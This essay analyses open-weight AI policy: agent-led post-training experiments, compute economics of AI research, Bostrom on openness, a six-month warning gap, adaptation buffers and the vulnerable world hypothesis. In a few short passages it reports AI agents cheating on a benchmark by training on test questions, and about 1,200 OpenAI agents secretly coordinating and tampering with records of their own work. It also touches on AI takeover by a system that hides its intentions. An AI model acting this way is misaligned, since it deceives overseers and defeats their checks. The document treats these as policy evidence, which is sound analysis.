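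That last point is a strong reason to doubt that an open developer would reach transformative AI first. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with no more than broad human guidance in March 2026, and 26% by August. A model that could do nearly all of that work would be worth more to its owner as a private workforce than as a free download. Publishing it would give every rival the same workforce, so a company that had released its earlier models openly would have its strongest motive yet to stop.

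A government might instead encourage open releases if it valued worldwide use of its country's models more than a lead in AI. China's government has favoured open releases so far, but it has also drafted rules that would let it review them.

### A network that trains its own model

In theory, a decentralised network could gather more chips than any company. By Epoch AI's count, the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The largest data centre held about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. Many of the rest probably sit idle for long periods.

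The largest active decentralised network Epoch AI found was doing 9 × 10^17 operations a second, about 1/300 of what a frontier data centre could do. Epoch AI doubts that such networks will match frontier training runs this decade.

Those figures cover only the final training run. A laboratory also uses computing power for experiments beforehand, and increasingly for the AI agents that design and run them. Scattered machines are better suited to this work than to the final run, because machines running separate experiments don't need fast connections to each other. A network might therefore contribute to AI research well before it could train a frontier model. But each participant would need hardware that could run a capable model, and somebody would have to decide which experiments were worth doing.

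### Communities that improve a published model

The remaining route is to start with weights that a company has already paid to train. Scott Alexander, a writer on AI risk, thinks this won't get anyone close to the frontier. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan to be open, because in 2016 he expected AI to consist of clever algorithms that could leak. Anyone with a copy could then have been "their own frontier lab". Because training turned out to need enormous computing power, he thinks people who have an open-weight model "can use it but not improve upon it".

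This isn't literally true, since people improve published models every day, and AI agents can now do much of the work. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a raw 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series. The raw model could continue a text but was poor at following instructions or solving problems. Each agent had a server with eight chips and access to public data. The agents received no research advice and could not get answers from a stronger model. The researchers scored the result on six kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and logic puzzles, and on a second set of tasks that the agents didn't know existed.

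| Version of the model | Score on known tasks | Score on hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' version | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Alibaba's standard version | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Alibaba's reasoning version | 80.5 | 63.0 |

In 104 hours, the agents matched the standard version that Alibaba's own staff had produced. The project cost about $12,000, nearly all of it for chips. If those chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of their top speed, the work took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than a two-thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and far too little to trigger any rule based on training computation.

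Progress has been quick. In March 2026, *PostTrainBench* (2026) set agents the easier task of improving a small model on a single test in ten hours with one chip. Some cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a model that somebody else had already finished.

Still, the agents in *Athanor* were catching up with a known result. Zhou and colleagues found that the agents combined established methods and settled within an hour on the same main source of data, reasoning examples distilled from stronger models. Progress also became expensive, and the last six points on the known tasks cost about $8,000. Kimi K3 is 700 times the size of the model in *Athanor*, so the same project would cost about $8 million if the price rose in line with total size. A startup could afford that, but it would probably get a better Kimi K3 rather than a model ahead of those from the closed laboratories.

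The agents were also closed models. Anthropic could refuse to serve customers who used Claude this way, which gives regulators a point of control that they would lose if open models could do the research equally well. Several experiments suggest that open models can do some of it:

- *Diversity over Scale* (2026) had five small open-weight models propose programs and kept the ones that worked. Together they matched the best of the five at 63% of its cost.
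- *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that an open model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights, without any training, and gained 6.6 points on problems it had not seen. Only the largest model in its family managed this.
- *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes an automated researcher that repeatedly changed the training program of a small model and tested each change for five minutes on one chip. It reduced the model's error in predicting text by 2.4 times as much as an earlier program of the same kind, which had stopped making progress after about 255 tests.

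These gains are real but modest, and none of the experiments involved a model near the frontier. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that much apparent self-improvement comes from better software around the model. This is a mixed result for regulators, because anyone can copy such software, but it doesn't by itself start a loop in which each model builds a smarter one.

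### What computing power does for AI research

Whether a community could ever start such a loop depends partly on how far clever research can replace computing power. Economists describe this with an equation. In the version that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use, algorithms improve at the rate

θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the quality of existing algorithms and F is research effort, which combines computing power for experiments with the labour of human and AI researchers. The exponent φ captures whether ideas get easier or harder to find, λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and θ is a constant.

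Whitfill and Wu used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well labour substitutes for computing power. A value above 1 means that more researchers can make up for fewer chips. Their basic model gave 2.58. When they assumed that researchers must test ideas at close to the size of the latest models, the estimate fell to about zero, meaning that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra chips. They had only 27 data points and had to guess how much computing power went to research, so it remains unclear whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips.

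For a community with open weights, the answer matters less than it seems, because AI researchers also run on chips. Suppose a community has the same AI model as a laboratory but a thousandth of its computing power and human staff. It can run a thousandth as many experiments and AI researchers, so F is a thousandth as large in either model. Its algorithms then improve 1,000 times more slowly if λ is 1, or about 32 times more slowly if λ is 0.5 because large teams duplicate a lot of work. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer could run the equivalent of at least several million of them. A thousandth of that would still be several thousand researchers, more than most universities have, but far too few to win a race against the developer.

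Alexander is therefore right about the race, though not about improvement in general. He would be wrong about both if somebody discovered a method that made AI so much more efficient that ordinary hardware was enough. Bostrom concluded that openness would then make a small group more likely to win, because anyone could add the final insight to a shared stock of ideas. Nothing published so far looks like that insight, but nobody could rule it out from the record of earlier algorithms.

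An intelligence explosion might also leave open work much further behind. Chan and colleagues cite estimates implying that, after full automation, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half if nothing else got in the way. If a closed laboratory worked at that pace for a year while open developers, with fewer chips, only doubled theirs, the laboratory would make ten years of progress at today's speed and the open developers two. A six-month gap would grow to eight and a half years of progress at today's speed, so open developers would no longer match the laboratory's results soon after.

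But that requires the laboratory to keep its advances to itself. If it sold access to its new models, open developers could learn from the models' answers and use the models to do research.

### How openness affects the race

Open developers can influence transformative AI without building it, because a close follower changes what the leader can do without losing its lead. This is the main worry in Bostrom's 2017 paper. He used "openness" mostly to mean publishing code, algorithms and ideas promptly, since few people were then discussing the release of trained weights.

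He thought that if a single laboratory became more open, it would probably speed up AI development a little. A general rule requiring openness could speed it up or slow it down, because it would spread ideas but reduce the reward for having them. He considered the effect on competition more important. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race between them is closer.

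Bostrom imagined a case in which making a finished system safe took six more months of work. In a close race, a leader who did that work might lose the lead to someone less careful, and the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without doing it. The leader would also hesitate to use a safety measure that made its AI much slower.

His six months now look realistic. By most measurements, the best open models are two to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a closed laboratory that spent half a year on safety could use up its whole lead. If a government made only the closed laboratories pause, firms that publish their weights could catch up within months and then continue, although they would have no newer closed models to learn from. Such a rule would make it more likely that open work produced transformative AI first.

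In *Clopen AI*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, Krakovna (2016) pointed out that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness. Krakovna thought many people had good reason to fear concentrating the power to create human-level AI and decide its values. Bostrom accepted that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI, but did not find this argument decisive. The programmer who blogs as antirez finds it nearly decisive. He wrote in July 2026 that AI might cause human extinction, but that the danger lay in a few unelected chief executives making the decisions, not in open models.

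Bostrom also assumed that safety research would be fairly open whatever happened, so further openness would help it less than it helped the rest of AI. That assumption has held up less well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that some safety research needs direct access to a model's weights, which a company's online service doesn't provide. The tests that removed the safeguards from 21 models, for example, would have been impossible without published weights. But researchers don't need the newest model for this benefit, and can learn a lot from one that is six months old.

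### Six months of warning

Alexander estimates that open models are about six months behind closed ones, and he sees this gap as a safety margin. If the closed models are aligned (they do what their developers intend), they will have those months to warn people about what open models will soon be able to do, prepare defences and plan a strategy. He thinks defenders would keep the advantage afterwards because they would still have the better models.

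Six months is at the generous end of the estimates for the best open models. Laboratories know about their own models before releasing them, so the warning could start earlier if they shared what they know. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting laws either don't properly cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what to report. They recommend requiring companies to disclose, among other things, how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms are improving.

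One attempt to measure how much AI speeds up its own development shows the difficulty. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI help with writing code explained about 80% of the speed-up. Salvaggio is sceptical because Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public and removed the most useful evidence from the published version. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence might help competitors.

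If METR is right, AI now progresses as much in six months as it used to in a year. At ten times the old speed, it would make five years of progress in six months. AI could also speed up some of the preparations, such as finding and fixing software flaws, but it could do less to speed up training hospital staff or passing laws.

The argument also fails if the closed models are unsafe. Alexander makes it on the condition that they are aligned, and he says nobody yet knows how to align AI. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face illustrates the risk. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to work on their tests separately, but they set up a makeshift message board to coordinate and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. A laboratory can hardly rely on such systems to warn it about other people's models. But the first danger would then come from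 the closed laboratory, and regulating open weights would do nothing about it.

*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that a rogue AI spreading across the internet, such as an open model that escaped human control, would gain little power. It says people should worry more about AI systems inside influential institutions.

A warning is least useful where attack is easier than defence. Bostrom's example is a microbe that is cheap to engineer but extremely expensive to protect against. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person after another. Six months' warning might be enough to fix the most important software but not to build vaccine factories around the world, so preparations for biological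 attacks have to begin before any laboratory reports that its model can help with one.

### Using the delay to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed treating this gap as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that governments focused too much on changing what AI can do and too little on helping society cope with it.

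Toner's argument depends on separating two goals of regulation. A government may want to influence the most advanced models at any given time, which need huge data centres and are fairly easy to find. Or it may want to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, out of dangerous hands. The second goal gets harder every year because the cost of reproducing any given ability keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

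Toner therefore favours limited delays over permanent restriction. Governments could use the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, watch for disease outbreaks and help power grid operators improve their security. They could gain more time by forecasting new abilities earlier and keeping them private for a while. The forum post similarly suggests that if open models ever catch up with closed ones, developers would have to give people time to use a model for defence before publishing its weights.

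Toner sets two limits on the argument. The buffer may be too short if several new threats arrive within a few years. The argument also covers only people misusing AI, not AI taking over. People have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Toner thinks measures aimed at the frontier, such as chip controls, are more promising for transformative AI.

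The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan emphasise adaptation even more in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that if restrictions can provide only a few months' delay, governments should focus on defences that work wherever an attack comes from. They point out that automated tools have been better than humans at finding some software flaws for years, and that defenders made good use of these tools even though they were free to everyone. They admit that the early internet is a less reassuring example, since 15-year-olds took down major shopping sites.

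They also explain why governments have done so little of this. The president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, whereas defending schools, hospitals and power grids requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies. This is a good argument for improving government, but also a reason to doubt that anyone would use a six-month delay well, and a longer delay would not help much if officials still did not work on these defences.

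### The case for waiting

Alexander expects open weights to become unsustainable eventually, but for political reasons he doesn't want to campaign against them now. He thinks people hate making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but will accept almost anything once one has begun. In his view, campaigning for early action therefore uses up a lot of goodwill, and people should do it only when the first disaster would come too late to serve as a warning.

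By that test, he thinks the risk of an AI takeover justifies early action. A system intelligent enough to succeed would hide its intentions until it was ready, so a smaller disaster might not come first. Crime with open models doesn't justify early action, because if criminals used them to steal billions of dollars, governments would respond long before the internet collapsed.

He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most attackers are incompetent, and the median death toll of the attacks by non-state groups listed on Wikipedia is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. He expects that if someone used an AI's help to kill two people with anthrax, the government would panic and ban everything.

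Alexander himself raises the strongest objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI is only a little help. Suppose terrorists make an attempt once every four years on average, and AI takes two years to go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. There is about a 61% chance of no attempt in those two years, in which case the first warning would be a catastrophe. Alexander replies that AI would also make attempts more frequent. If it tripled their frequency, the chance of no attempt would fall to about 22%, much better but still high for a risk of this size. He adds that hacking alone would probably alarm governments enough to act.

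Even a small attack might not serve as a warning, because investigators would have to discover that AI had helped. If the attacker ran an open model offline, no company would have a record of its use.

Waiting has another drawback, which Alexander doesn't discuss. After a disaster, a government could stop the next open release but could not recall the model that caused the harm. Waiting therefore works only if the world can tolerate that model remaining available permanently.

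Governments might not react as he predicts either, because people can take notice of a small disaster and still disagree about how to respond. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter about pacing AI development after the attack on Hugging Face. But supporters of open weights cited the same attack as proof that defenders need open models.

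### If devastation becomes cheap

Waiting would be a serious mistake if the first disaster could be enormous. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal placed between two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and no government could have confiscated all the glass. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed even if governments had responded well, and that people were lucky that bombs need rare materials.

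Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps advancing, some invention will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or something equally bad. Under present conditions, states can't reliably stop individuals from carrying out secret plans, the world has no dependable way to solve global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

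An open-weight model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus might be an invention of this kind. Anyone could copy the model, and nobody could see who was using it. Bostrom says full protection would require constant surveillance of everyone, in some cases before the invention existed. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely watched companies make all synthetic DNA, so that nobody else owned a machine for it. This would leave the model in circulation but make its advice harder to use. Kapoor and Narayanan favour similar checks, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

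The economist Robin Hanson criticises the hypothesis in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He has never seen a data series supporting the common claim that technology is making it easier for small groups to do great harm, whether with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worries that extreme and unlikely cases lead to bad policy, much as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law.

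Hanson's objection is a good reason not to build a surveillance state on a thought experiment, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because an invention of the kind Bostrom fears might not show up in the trend beforehand. Governments could also collect some of the missing data. AI companies have begun to run trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon, and Toner wants more of this work. If an independent body repeated such a trial with every major open-weight model, after removing its refusals, officials could measure any growth in the danger and act before an attack.
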